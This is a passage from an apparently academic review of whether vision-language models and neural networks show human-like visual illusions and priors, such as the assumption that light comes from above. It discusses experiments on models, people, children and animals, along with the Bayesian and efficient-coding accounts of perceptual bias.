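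The results for the rotating snakes were mixed. The models described the control images as rotating too, which suggests recognition. But when asked the neutral question with thinking on, Sonnet almost always chose the direction people would see each illusion rotate (D = 0.99). Haiku mostly chose one direction regardless of the drawing.

The false fact also affected answers differently for illusions and controls. Watanabe told the models that the side opposite the illusory one was slightly larger, then asked which side looked larger. When the models named a side, they chose the illusory one 81% to 87% of the time. In control images, where the side falsely described as larger was chosen at random, Sonnet agreed with the statement in 84% of the answers that named a side. Something about the illusion images therefore outweighed a statement that Sonnet usually accepted.

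### Perceptual bias or learned description?

Watanabe argues that new drawings and reversed inducers make it less likely that the models only remembered facts about famous figures. But a model that remembers a rule could also change its answer when the inducers are reversed. It could recognise the Müller-Lyer figure, recall that the line with outward fins looks longer, find that line and name it. Swapping the fins would then switch its answer. A D of 1 therefore excludes a memorised answer such as "top", but not a memorised rule like this one.

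The thinking results are compatible with such a rule, because thinking lets a model name the figure and apply what it knows. Haiku's D rose from 0.55 to 0.77 with thinking on. But thinking could also help a model report a bias already present in how it processed the image. Sonnet's average after learning the truth was high even without thinking, so it did not need to spell out the rule.

The vertical-horizontal and Jastrow illusions had no reliable effect in any setting after the models learned the truth, and the Ponzo illusion worked only for Haiku with thinking. These results count against recall as the whole explanation, because we might then expect every famous figure to work. But some rules may be harder to apply than others, and the drawings themselves could be weak. Shinozaki and colleagues had to discard their own Ponzo figure because only 29% of people saw the difference it should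 have produced, and Watanabe did not test people.

The images with real 10% differences had no inducers, so "same" was the correct answer whenever the fins were present. A model could therefore answer correctly about the physical fact by measuring the lines or by remembering the textbook answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave correct answers of this kind in the experiment by Shinozaki and colleagues, but failed on the lookalikes. Adding a 10% difference to Watanabe's illusion images would show whether the newer Claude models fail in the same way.

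Perceptual bias and recall probably both contribute. Recognition is enough to explain the results for figures where the models gave the same answers to the control images. Either a perceptual bias or a learned description could explain Sonnet's D of 1.00 on the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures. Watanabe and colleagues' line-and-dots figure, which the models could not name, offers some evidence for a bias without recall, although a preference for certain dots may have contributed.

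### What "is" and "looks" measure

The wording of the question also changes which answer counts as a success. Zhang and colleagues counted it as human-like when a model called two identical objects different. The same answer would be an error for Vo and colleagues and for Sun and colleagues. The word "larger" can refer to the flat image or to the scene it depicts. If cars along a receding road are the same size on the page, the farthest one would have to be the largest in reality.

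If a model gives the illusory answer to "Which line is longer?", its processing may be biased, or it may have taken a question about actual length as one about appearance. "Which line looks longer?" is clearer, but a model can answer it correctly just by knowing what people say. People didn't entirely separate the two questions either. In the experiment by Shinozaki and colleagues, the majority answer about the actual features was wrong for 37.5% of the genuine illusions.

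An instruction to ignore background knowledge can have a similar effect on a model. For size illusions, Sun and colleagues told models to set aside what they knew and use only "direct visual perception". GPT-5's accuracy changed dramatically:

| Picture | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original illusion | 98% | 14% |
| Altered illusion | 2% | 66% |
| Original control | 100% | 100% |
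| Altered control | 60% | 65% |

With the instruction, GPT-5 did worse on the originals and better on the altered versions. The researchers conclude that it could see the changes once the instruction had suppressed its memory. But the same pattern would appear if the instruction had only made GPT-5 more willing to answer "different". With the two kinds of illusion weighted equally, its accuracy fell from 50% to 40%.

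In the controls without inducers, GPT-5 still called every equal pair equal, so its new errors on the original illusions depended on the inducers. A human-like bias that memory normally hides would produce such errors. But GPT-5 could also have taken "direct visual perception" as a request to describe how the figure looks. It was asked only whether the objects were the same or different, so its answers don't show whether it erred in the same direction as people do.

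To separate these explanations, researchers could show a model both genuine illusions and lookalikes, and ask which side "is" larger and which "looks" larger. They could also describe the figure in words, without a picture, and ask what people would see. A model that answered correctly would have the knowledge needed to imitate the illusion, though this would not prove that it used that knowledge when given the picture. If a model showed an illusion that it could not predict from a description, that would be better evidence of a perceptual bias.

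### Testing the vision encoder

In the three-part design described earlier, the vision encoder processes the picture without the question, so its features are the same whether the question uses "is" or "looks". If those features already made one Müller-Lyer line resemble a longer line, that bias could not depend on how the language model processed the question.

Vo and colleagues compared the encoder with later stages in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. They trained linear probes to distinguish four-legged animals from five-legged ones and, separately, four rectangles from five:

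| Readout | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the vision encoder | 95% | 99% |
| Probe of the language model's last layer | 89% | 100% |
| Written answers | 50% | 66% |

The model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and that the language model overrides it with what it has learned about animals. The results for the rectangles suggest that this is only part of the explanation. There is no usual number of rectangles to remember, yet the written answers were still far less accurate than the probes. The model seems to have trouble turning what it encodes into a count, and its knowledge of animals makes the problem worse.

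The score for animals may also overstate what the encoder detects. An image generator made the five-legged animals by editing four-legged ones, so a probe could have learned to spot traces of the editing. The rectangles avoid this problem because a computer program drew both versions.

Another method is to find the layer at which the image begins to affect the language model. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) compares a model's internal activations with and without the image, layer by layer. The difference grows sharply from a certain layer, particularly for questions that require the image. To study illusions, researchers could instead compare the activations for a genuine figure and its lookalike. If the activations differed clearly in the early layers but the answer stayed the same, the failure would lie in how the later layers used the difference.

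None of these experiments tests whether an encoder has a human-like illusion. The Müller-Lyer test in MindSet: Vision could, if its decoder learned to estimate real lengths accurately in figures with fins. If the remaining errors were in the same direction as human errors and reversed when the fins were swapped, the encoder's features would contain a human-like bias.

The type of encoder also matters, because some of the captions that CLIP learned from may have named or explained illusions. An encoder trained only on images could not have learned about illusions from captions. Researchers would then need to test whether the language model uses the biased features, for example by changing them and checking whether the model gives different answers about length.

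## How does a training set differ from a lifetime of seeing?

People usually assume that light comes from above, and psychologists usually attribute this to experience, because the sun and most lamps are overhead. For a model, the equivalent explanation would be its training images. But researchers disagree about the role of experience even in people. Photographs and captions also differ from everyday vision in ways that could strengthen an assumption, weaken it or keep a model from learning it.

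### Changing an assumption by touch

Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Re-learning the light source prior*, tested whether new experience could change the direction adults assume light comes from. People first judged the shapes of shaded discs by eye at many orientations, which showed the light direction each person assumed. During training they could also feel the discs. The shapes they felt matched a light 30° to one side of the assumed direction, so some discs that looked like bumps felt like dents. When they judged by eye alone again, their assumed light direction had shifted towards the new one. Croydon and colleagues put the shift at about 10° after an hour and a half of training.

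The change carried over to a different task, in which people judged the lightness of a surface resembling a folded card. They had apparently learned something about light and not just which discs to call convex. This is hard to reconcile with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the light people assume when judging shape is unrelated to the light they assume when judging lightness. If the two assumptions were completely separate, training one should not have changed the other. Both results could be right if the assumptions are separate but feedback from touch updates them together.

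Training can change an assumption in one task but not in another. *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior* describes an experiment in which people trained by sight and touch in surroundings that contradicted their usual assumptions. Afterwards, the direction they assumed light came from had changed when they judged shapes but not when they searched for an odd disc. The search results did show a change in the convexity prior. People usually search more efficiently when the other discs look convex than when they look concave, and training reduced this difference. An experimenter who used only the search task would have missed the change in assumed lighting direction.

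In *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010) asked what makes this kind of training work. They gave three groups of 10 or 11 people feedback that again matched a light 30° away from where each person assumed it was. The first group felt the discs. The second felt them and also saw them in depth, through glasses that gave each eye a slightly different view. The third only looked, and saw a disc in depth only when someone in the first group would have been touching it.

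| Feedback | When it revealed the shape | Effect on the assumed light |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | After a first look with one eye | Shift from the first session |
| Touch and continuous depth | As soon as the discs appeared | Reliable shift only in the last test on the second day |
| Intermittent depth | After a first look with one eye | As large as with touch |

The group that saw depth continuously had the most information but learned the least. Adams, Kerrigan and Graf attribute this to what they call an "oops" factor, which means that people change an assumption when they have seen a shape one way and then have to correct themselves. Continuous depth prevented the mistake, so this group had nothing to correct. Touch had no special effect of its own, but in daily life it often comes after a first look and so provides many corrections.

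Few corrections were needed. Two lights 30° apart imply different shapes at only four of the experiment's 24 orientations. The researchers repeated those four more often, but those orientations still made up only 32 of the 112 trials in a training block.

People who had trained by touch still showed the shift in tests over the following week, despite days of ordinary overhead light. Adams, Kerrigan and Graf suggest that the participants had learned an assumption for the laboratory, separate from the one they used elsewhere.

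### Does the light assumption grow with age?

The training experiments show that experience can adjust an adult's assumption about light, but the assumption could still be present from birth. Studies of children seem to disagree about how it develops.

Stone analysed the answers of 171 children aged between 4.6 and 10.8 years. The share of answers consistent with light from above rose from 57% in the youngest group to 80% in the oldest. Stone estimated that the prior probability of light from above increased by about 0.034 a year. If the increase had been steady from birth, children would have had no preference at 1.6 years for naturalistic pictures and at 3.6 years for embossed symbols. Yet Stone also cites an experiment in which infants of seven months, but not five, responded to a picture of a dome as if the light came from above. Either the increase is not steady, or the infants' test,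 which did not require them to say "in" or "out", measured something different.

Croydon and colleagues found no change with age in 36 children between 7 and 14, half of them autistic, and the children's results matched those of adults. Pickard-Jones, d'Avossa and Sapir (2020) tested children aged 5 to 11 in *3D shape-from-shading relies on a light source prior that does not change*. Children assumed that light came from above and to the left as soon as they responded to shading at all, and this direction did not depend on age. But older children were better at reporting shape from shading.

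These results conflict less than they seem, because the researchers measured different things. Stone estimated how strongly children favoured light from above over light from below. The other two teams measured the direction of the assumed light, which in the rotation procedure is arctan(k₂/k₁). A child with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = −0.2 and an adult with k₁ = 3 and k₂ = −0.6 both assume a light 11° to the left, but the adult's answers follow the shading much more consistently. The direction could therefore stay the same throughout childhood while the answers became more consistent, which is what Pickard-Jones and colleagues observed. Croydon and colleagues acknowledge that small samples may also have hidden some change.

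It is harder to say why the answers become more consistent. In a simplified version of Stone's model, for children with no preference between convex and concave shapes,

share of answers that fit overhead light = Φ(log(a / (1 − a)) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, a is the prior for light from above and σ is the amount of noise in the child's decisions. If σ is 1 at every age, the rise from 57% to 80% means that a grew from about 0.55 to 0.70. But a prior of 0.70 at every age would give the same percentages if the noise fell to about a fifth of its original level. Stone acknowledges this problem, and adds that even a genuine increase in the prior could come from learning or from a built-in course of development.

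Children may also change how they weigh the assumption about light against the one about shape. In *Interactions between "light-from-above" and convexity priors in visual development*, Thomas, Nardini and Mareschal (2010) showed a shaded ring to adults and to children aged 4 to 12. When the ring could not be both convex and lit from above, younger children saw it as convex, while older groups saw it as lit from above. Stone warns that raw answers can be misleading, because the 171 children in Stone's analysis called the naturalistic pictures convex more often than chance, yet their answers fitted a neutral convexity prior. Croydon and colleagues add that the youngest group in the study by Thomas and colleagues had only seven children.

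### Which way is up?

Thomas and colleagues suggest that young children rely on convexity because they can judge it relative to their own bodies, whereas the direction of light depends on which way is up in the world. A ceiling lamp is in front of a baby's face when the baby lies on its back, and above its head only when the baby sits or stands.

Barnett-Cowan, Ernst and Bülthoff (2018), in *Gravity-dependent change in the 'light-from-above' prior*, tested which direction adults treat as "above". They strapped seven men into a seat on a robot arm, tilted them sideways to 12 angles, including upside down, and had them judge shaded discs in the dark. In every position, the men assumed on average that the light came from 20° to 32° to the left of the top of the head, so when they were upside down, they assumed it came roughly from the floor.

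Gravity had a smaller effect. The assumed light moved slightly as the body tilted, and the researchers fitted the movement with

change = −0.52 × 14.7° × sin φ cos φ − 0.48 × 5.4° × sin φ,

where φ is the tilt of the head. The first term represents signals from the balance organs in the inner ear, and the second the slight counter-rotation of the eyes. The change predicted by this equation never exceeds about 6°. The balance-organ explanation is tentative, since Barnett-Cowan and colleagues note that two plain sine waves would fit the data equally well.

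A network has no balance organs, so "above" can only mean the top of the image unless something in the picture shows which way is up. This is a fairly small difference from people, whose assumed light direction mostly turns with the head. The experience behind the assumption differs more. People see the world with their heads at many angles, whereas most photographers hold the camera level.

### Chickens and chimpanzees

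The most direct test of whether experience creates the assumption that light comes from above is to raise an animal under different lighting. In 1970, Hershberger raised chickens in cages lit from below. According to Colombo's *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* (2017), the chickens still behaved as if light came from above, and Hershberger concluded that the assumption was probably innate. Stone notes, however, that in earlier work by Hess, chickens that had lived with light from below for their first seven weeks seemed to interpret pictures as if they were lit from below.

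Colombo argues that the assumption is not innate in people, because touch can change it and it develops during childhood. But an animal might be born expecting light from above and then refine the direction with experience. The training experiments cannot rule this out, because every participant was an adult who had spent years under overhead light.

Two species can live under the same sun and still make different assumptions about where light comes from. Turning a picture of shaded discs on its side weakens the impression of depth for people, but Proulx describes research in which it strengthened the impression for chimpanzees, as if they expected light from the side.

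Newer experiments give researchers much more control over what an animal sees. For *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (2024), researchers incubated eggs in darkness and raised 23 chicks in chambers that showed each one a single virtual object. Some saw the object as a line drawing, and others saw it with surface features. A similar experiment could show each chick one shaded object lit from above or below, which would help settle the conflict between Hershberger and Hess.

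### Upright pictures with an object in the middle

Photographers choose what to include, usually keep the camera upright and often put one object near the centre. Position is therefore a useful clue for a network that has to tell objects from backgrounds, as the probe experiment on 25 transformers showed. A network that can find the object by looking in the middle gains less from learning that objects tend to have convex outlines, so we expect this framing to weaken the figure convexity preference.

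People also tend to centre objects by looking at them. But before and after each glance, the same objects appear at the edge of vision or partly behind other things, so position is a less reliable clue. Engineers can reproduce some of this variety by training on random crops of photographs, which move the object and cut off parts of it. If centring matters, networks trained with tighter random crops should prefer convex regions more strongly.

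Another common adjustment removes information about light. Engineers often mirror training photographs left to right at random, because a mirrored cat is still a cat. If a share p of the original photographs has light from the left, the share after mirroring is

p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5,

whatever p was. Training images treated in this way can't teach a network that light comes from the left more often than from the right. Engineers rarely turn photographs upside down, so light from above remains more common than light from below. If such a network still leaned to the left like most people, the lean would have to come from something other than the distribution of its training images.

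### Sunlight, flash and studio lamps

Morgenstern and colleagues point out that light in the world comes from overhead "only on average", since the sun is often low and windows are at the side. According to *Lighting direction and visual field modulate perceived intensity of illumination*, earlier surveys found that a large majority of photographs and portrait paintings are also lit from above, but with the light coming from the left.

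The bias toward light from the left is well documented in art. *The thinker*, a study of lighting in sculpture, cites a survey by Sun and Perona in which 77% of 225 paintings were lit from the left. Carbon and Pastukhov (2018), in *Reliable Top-Left Light Convention Starts With Early Renaissance*, examined about 10,000 works and found a preference for top-left light from the Early Renaissance to 1900. Sun and Perona note in *Where is the Sun?* that computer-generated scenes mostly have this bias too.

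Nothing about the sun explains why light should come from the left, so the pattern in these surveys probably has more to do with the people who made the pictures. Artists may prefer light from the left because their own vision assumes it, or because it keeps the shadow of a right-handed painter's hand off the canvas. A model trained on such pictures could then acquire a human-like bias that comes from how people like to light a scene rather than from how light falls in the world.

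Studio lamps have a similar effect, because photographers choose where to put them. If they usually place the main lamp high and to one side, studio photographs will strengthen the assumption of light from above more than natural light would. Comparing networks trained on product photographs with networks trained on street scenes could test this.

A flash beside the lens lights a scene from the viewer's direction, so a bump and a dent both look brightest in the middle. Bayes' theorem predicts that even many flash photographs would not weaken the effect of the light-from-above prior on the usual test, a disc with a bright top. Suppose that out of 100 photographs, 56 have light from above, 14 have light from below and 30 were taken with flash. The disc's bright top rules out flash, and light from above accounts for 56/70 = 0.8 of the remaining photographs, the same share as if there had been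 no flash photographs. Flash does leave fewer examples from which a network can learn about the direction of light, which could matter in a small training set.

No one appears to have published a count of how often the light comes from each direction in a large training set, or how many of its photographs were taken with flash. The surveys of paintings and photographs are a poor substitute, because a model's training images also include screenshots, diagrams, advertisements and icons.

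### Still images and moving viewers

When a person walks around a bump, its shading changes little while its outline and position shift, which reveals that it is a bump. A visual system can learn from such movement how shading relates to shape. A photograph shows only one view, so a network trained on separate photographs has to infer this relationship from whatever other cues each picture contains. We expect it to learn a weaker connection between shading and shape, and therefore to rely less on any assumption about light.

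Motion illusions show the effect of missing movement more clearly. *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?* (2026) tested models that estimate movement between video frames. Even the model closest to human perception did not produce the smooth rotation that people see in the rotating snakes illusion. People see this rotation mainly in peripheral vision, an effect that none of the models reproduced. The models had no equivalent of peripheral vision, and models of this kind rarely include the small eye movements that constantly shift the image on the retina. They also can't separate their own movement from an object's, which the brain does with the help of a copy of each command it sends to the eyes.

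The video-prediction network that Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues trained on videos from cap-mounted cameras did produce rotation in the right directions. The wearers' head movements may have helped, but the network also differed from the motion-estimation models in design and task, so the comparison doesn't show that the videos made the difference.

Video from cameras worn by young children would match human experience more closely. It shows what a child looks at, from a child's height, with hands and toys close to the lens and the picture often tilted. Researchers have trained networks on such recordings, but no published study appears to have tested one on an illusion or on the grouping of shapes, although tests are available. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 models with people on four grouping tasks, such as recognising silhouettes and finding the odd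 object out. Several commercial models agreed with people much less than their benchmark scores would suggest. A network trained on a child's video could therefore group shapes in a more human way than one trained on web photographs, even if it were worse at recognising objects.

Even this video would lack some of what the child experiences. The camera follows the child's head rather than their eyes, and its single lens does not capture the depth information that two eyes provide.

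### Learning without touch

Babies also handle the objects they see. Cesanek, Taylor and Domini (2021), in *Persistent grasping errors produce depth cue reweighting in perception*, studied people who repeatedly reached for an object and found it larger or smaller than it looked. The errors changed how they reached, and persistent errors also changed how much they relied on different cues to depth. A network trained on photographs never reaches for anything, so it can't learn from a failed grasp that it mistook a dent for a bump.

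The experiment by Adams, Kerrigan and Graf suggests that the missing touch matters less than the missing correction. Depth information from the eyes worked as well as touch, provided that it arrived after a first impression. Network training also works by correction. In the simplest case, where a network outputs a probability p that a shape is convex, the size of the correction is proportional to

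p − y,

where y is 1 for a convex shape and 0 for a concave one. If the network gives a bump a probability of 0.2, the correction is −0.8. If it gives the bump 0.98, the correction is only −0.02, a fortieth of the size.

Most photographs contain outlines, cast shadows or familiar objects that reveal a shape without any assumption about light. A network that has learned to use those cues makes few mistakes about shape, so it receives few corrections that would teach it where light usually comes from. The result is something like the poor learning in the group that had continuous depth. Adams, Kerrigan and Graf compare their result with "blocking" in animal learning, in which an animal that can already predict an event from one signal learns little about a second signal. A network could therefore be trained on millions of scenes lit from above and still have only a weak prior that light comes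 from above.

Researchers could test this by training two copies of a shape-estimating network on the same rendered objects, with the same mixture of light directions, but removing the cast shadows and blurring the outlines in one set of images. The copy trained on the altered images should develop a stronger assumption that light comes from above, even though such light is equally common in both sets.

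For most photographs, though, the training task doesn't involve shape. Training corrects a classifier when it mistakes a cup for a bowl, but not when it takes the cup's hollow for a bulge and still answers "cup".

### Learning about scenes from text

Mao and colleagues note that a vision-language model can often recall the answer to an illusion that researchers took from the internet. It could also learn more general expectations from text, for example that lamps hang from ceilings and balls are round.

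In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how much a language model learns about the visual world from text alone. They trained language models on different mixtures of text, connected each to a vision encoder, trained the combined models on images and tested them on 16 sets of questions about pictures. The later training was the same for every model, so differences in the scores had to come from the text.

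Descriptions of the visual world helped only up to a point. In mixtures where 60% of the text involved reasoning, such as code and mathematics, average accuracy rose from 31.9% to 32.7% as the share of visual description increased from 5% to 15%, then fell to 31.6% when the share reached 30%. These differences are small, and the researchers used one random seed throughout, so chance could account for some of them. Reasoning text had a clearer benefit, which continued until such text made up about three quarters of the mixture.

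The text affected some abilities more than others. Reasoning about pictures came largely from the language model and improved with every vision encoder the researchers tried. Perceiving details depended more on the encoder and on the later training with images. If the same is true of ambiguous shading, a model's tendency to see a disc as a bump would depend mainly on images, while its answer to a question about the disc could also depend on text.

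Han, Tong and colleagues use "visual prior" to mean knowledge that helps a model with visual tasks, and they distinguish it from a Bayesian prior. Their experiments therefore don't show that text teaches a model to treat light from above as more probable, though text could plausibly do so. Language models can write programs that draw three-dimensional scenes, and each program has to specify where the light is. If most of the programs in the training text place it above the scene, a language model could learn where light usually comes from without any images.

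Researchers could find out by using the same method with a different test, though psychologists could not run a comparable experiment with a child. The researchers would train two language models, one on the full text and one on the same text without passages and programs about lighting, and then connect both to the same encoder. If only the model trained on the full text favoured light from above in ambiguous pictures, its preference would come from language.

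### Weights that stay fixed

A person's assumptions keep changing. Touching misleading discs for an afternoon can shift the direction from which an adult assumes light comes, and people can learn different lighting directions for different surroundings, as Kobayashi and colleagues note, citing Kerrigan and Adams. A released model doesn't learn this way, because answering questions doesn't change its weights. If a user showed it a thousand rooms lit from below, it would still respond to a shaded disc in a new conversation just as it did before.

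This makes a model easier to test. An experimenter can run each trial in a new conversation, so the first 999 pictures won't affect the thousandth. People get tired, notice patterns and may adjust to the pictures during a session.

But a model's answers can change within a conversation, because it processes the earlier images and text along with the new question. An experimenter could imitate the touch experiments by asking a model to judge the shapes of some shaded discs, giving it answers that fit a light 30° to one side, and then testing it on new discs. If its answers shifted towards the new light, the experimenter could test whether its judgements of lightness had shifted too, as Adams, Graf and Ernst did with people. Any change would last only as long as the conversation, whereas people kept theirs for days.

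### From an illusion back to its source

When people see the same illusion, psychologists often infer that they have had similar experiences. For example, people in Japan and Italy both assume that light comes from above, and both have lived under the same sun. The chickens and chimpanzees show that this inference is unreliable even for animals, and it is even less reliable for models.

Suppose ten vision-language models all favour light from above and to the left. If people from ten countries shared this bias, it would suggest a common cause in the environment or in human biology. But the models may have learned from many of the same web pages, or even use the same vision encoder, in which case they provide far fewer than ten independent observations. The bias to the left could reflect the habits of painters and photographers, and the models' written answers could reflect textbook descriptions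 of human vision.

A missing illusion is also hard to interpret. If a model shows no sign of assuming that light comes from above, we can't conclude that such light was rare in its training images. Other cues may have made the assumption unnecessary, or the training task may never have required the model to judge shape.

Researchers can examine a training set directly, which they can't do with a person's past. *Illumination and Shadows in Head Rotation* (2023) labelled face photographs by the direction of the light and averaged the faces in each group. The direction was clearly visible in the averages, but individual faces varied so much that the spread within each group was about ten times the distance between the group averages. It would therefore be difficult to sort millions of photographs automatically without many errors in the counts. Light is also easier to label on faces than on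 unfamiliar surfaces, because everyone knows the shape of a face. On an unfamiliar surface, a person labelling the light may rely on the same assumption that the researchers want to explain.

Engineers can also write an assumption about light directly into a system. *Outdoor inverse rendering from a single image using multiview self-supervision* (2021) trains a network to estimate shape, surface colour and light from a single photograph. It builds a model of natural light from 79 outdoor panoramas, each described by 27 numbers, and penalises the network during training for estimating unusual lighting. It rotates every panorama through a full circle in steps of 10°, keeping the sky on top, so the model does not favour light from the left or the right. These assumptions are stated openly, so no illusion is needed to discover them, but an illusion test could show whether the system's estimates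 follow them when the shading is ambiguous.

The greatest advantage of a training set is that researchers can change the images and repeat the learning, as in the experiments on lighting, motion and scrambled photographs. They can also test a network before it has learned anything, whereas an infant has seen months of overhead light before it can join a shading study. These methods work best for small networks with public training data. Developers of the largest commercial models seldom publish their training data, and retraining such a model to study one assumption would be very expensive.

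One equivalent of Hershberger's cages would be to render the same upright rooms and landscapes twice, once lit from above and once from below, and train one copy of the network on each set. Turning every training photograph upside down would be a worse test, because it would also put the sky at the bottom and the floor at the top. That would probably reverse a network's preference for bright tops whether the network had learned about light or only about the usual position of the sky.

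## When does a bias show that a model has learned a prior?

Researchers who use illusions to find out what a model has learned usually argue as follows:

1. The model resolves ambiguous images in a regular direction.
2. That direction matches a regularity of the world.
3. Therefore, the model has learned that regularity as a prior.

A regular pattern in the model's answers is the easiest part to establish. Repeated trials can show that the pattern is not due to chance, and tests with rotated or reversed pictures can rule out a fixed preference for one answer.

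A bias that matches the world is weaker evidence of a learned prior than it seems, because the match can arise by chance. Suppose random starting weights give each network an arbitrary preference for shading consistent with light from either above or below. Half of these networks will appear to assume that light comes from above. A more specific match is more convincing. If the light in the training images came mostly from 20° left of overhead, an arbitrary assumed direction would fall within 5° of that only about 3% of the time.

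Several regularities can also predict the same bias. A network could treat bright-topped discs as normal because light comes from overhead or because skies are bright. MotionNet, which judged low-contrast patterns to be slow, had learned a real regularity, but it belongs to the likelihood rather than the prior.

### One bias, many priors

Even when an experimenter has found the right regularity, one bias doesn't show how strong the prior is. Suppose that a system estimates the length of a line from a noisy measurement m, and expects lengths to follow a bell curve around an average μ. If the noise also follows a bell curve, the Bayesian estimate is

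estimate = w × m + (1 − w) × μ, where w = σp² / (σp² + σm²).

The weight that the system gives to the measurement is w = σp²/(σp² + σm²), where σm is the standard deviation of the noise and σp is the width of the prior. With noise of 1 and a prior width of 2, w is 4/5, or 0.8. With noise of 2 and a prior width of 4, w is 16/20, also 0.8. If the average line is 10 cm long, both systems will on average judge a 15 cm line to be 14 cm long, although one has a prior twice as wide as the other.

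*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) reports that, in simulated data, the fitted values for the noise and the prior width were strongly correlated because many combinations of the two fit the data. Fixing one of them at its true value made the estimates considerably more accurate. In an experiment with people, the equivalent is to measure the noise separately beforehand.

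We could also distinguish the two systems by the spread of their repeated answers, which would be 0.8 cm for one and 1.6 cm for the other. But random errors in giving the answer add to the spread, and many networks always give the same output for the same picture.

A better method is to add noise to the picture. Added noise with a standard deviation of 2 raises the total noise variance from 1 to 5 in one system and from 4 to 8 in the other. The weights become 4/9 = 0.44 and 16/24 = 0.67, so the average judgements of the 15 cm line differ, at 12.2 cm and 13.3 cm. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* reaches a similar conclusion for a broad range of tasks. Experimenters can in principle recover both the prior and the encoding from behaviour, but they often need data from several noise levels to do so reliably.

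This only works if the system takes the added noise into account. A network trained only on clean pictures may not have learned that measurements from noisy pictures are less reliable. It could keep giving those measurements a weight of 0.8, and the two systems would remain indistinguishable.

Unequal penalties for errors can also produce a bias that looks like the effect of a prior. Suppose a network gives "convex" a probability of 0.4, but its training penalised missed bumps twice as heavily as missed dents. Answering "concave" has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, while answering "convex" has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The network will therefore answer "convex" even though it gives "concave" a higher probability. *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision* confirms that experimenters can confuse a prior with an unknown loss function, the rule that sets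 these penalties. Here too, they can distinguish the two by testing at several noise levels.

### Biases away from common values

In the examples so far, a prior pulls estimates towards common values. But learning which values are common can also push a system's estimates away from them. The reason is efficient coding, the principle that a system with limited capacity should encode common values more precisely than rare ones.

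Wei and Stocker combine this principle with Bayesian estimation in *Efficient coding provides a direct link between prior and likelihood*. In an invented example, lines within 10° of horizontal are twice as common as steeper ones. An efficient system might give each degree within that range one unit on its internal scale, and each degree beyond it half a unit. Internal noise leaves the system uncertain by up to 4 units either way. When it reads 10°, the true angle could be anywhere from 6° to 18°, because 4 units cover 4° below 10° and 8° above it.

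The prior doesn't correct this imbalance. Lines are half as common on the far side, but the range there is twice as wide, so the line is equally likely to be on either side. The average angle is 8° on the near side and 14° on the far side, so the estimate is 11°. The system has moved its estimate away from horizontal because horizontal lines are common.

More generally, Wei and Stocker show that the average error at an orientation θ is approximately

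b(θ) = C × d/dθ [1 / p(θ)²],

where p(θ) is how common the orientation is and C is a positive constant. As θ moves away from a common orientation, p(θ) falls and 1/p(θ)² rises, so the error points away from the common orientation. The approximation holds when the noise is small enough for p(θ) to keep rising or falling over the whole range of uncertainty.

Perception is often biased away from what an observer expects, according to Wei and Stocker (2015) in *A Bayesian observer model constrained by Efficient coding can explain "anti-Bayesian" percepts*. For example, people judge lines to be further from horizontal and vertical than they are, and this error shrinks when the picture itself is noisy. Their model predicts both effects. Noise in the picture widens the range of possible angles equally on both sides, so the prior's pull towards common angles counts for more. *An efficient Bayesian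 observer model of attractive and repulsive temporal context effects* distinguishes this from conditions that increase internal noise, such as brief presentation and low contrast.

Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, found both attractive and repulsive errors in a single network. Its encoder compressed each picture into a code of five numbers, and its generator turned such codes back into pictures. A third part, the discriminator, learned to distinguish the encoder's picture-code pairs from the generator's, while the encoder and generator learned to make their pairs alike. The pictures were small striped patches with varying amounts of noise, and horizontal and vertical stripes were the most common.

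When the stripes were clear, the network reproduced their orientation accurately. When noise hid them, the network mostly produced horizontal or vertical stripes. Adding noise to the five-number codes instead of the pictures moved the average orientation of the network's output away from horizontal and vertical, and more noise moved it further. The network also encoded horizontal and vertical stripes most precisely, as the efficient coding principle predicts.

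The researchers did not give this network a prior or tell it which orientations to encode precisely. But they did add its internal noise, so an ordinary network without such noise may not show this repulsion. They also chose how to average the noisy answers, and the size of the bias changed when they used a rule that penalised large errors more heavily. The uneven precision may also be temporary, since Jeon and colleagues note that it faded in the networks studied by Benjamin and colleagues once training had fully converged.

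An experimenter who knows only the direction of a bias could infer the opposite of what a network has learned. A network that judges lines to be more diagonal than they are may have learned either that diagonal lines are common or that horizontal and vertical lines are.

Changing which values are common during an experiment can help to separate the effects of the prior from those of the encoding. In *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025), people saw probabilities that clustered around two values. Their estimates moved towards those values, as expected if they had adapted their prior to the clusters. Adapting their encoding should have moved the estimates away. Researchers could run a similar test within a conversation with a vision-language model. In the usual design, the vision encoder stays fixed and processes each picture separately,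 so any shift in the answers would have to arise after the encoder.

### Causes other than a prior

An observer with a poor memory can make the same average error as one with a prior. Suppose it measures each line perfectly but on a fifth of trials reports the length of a randomly chosen earlier line. Its average answer for the 15 cm line will be 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 10 = 14 cm, the same as in the Bayesian example. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Network model unifies recency and central tendency biases* (2024) describes a model of this kind, in which lingering memories of recent items draw judgements towards the average without a separate assumption about what the average is. The two observers can be distinguished by their individual answers, because this one would usually say 15 cm, whereas the Bayesian one's answers would cluster around 14 cm. Showing a vision-language model each picture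 in a new conversation would rule out this kind of memory error.

Researchers can test an untrained copy of a network to see which answers its architecture favours, but this test can't show how the architecture influences what the network learns from its images. To find that out, they have to train different architectures on the same images. The training objective also matters, as it did for the networks that removed noise or blur.

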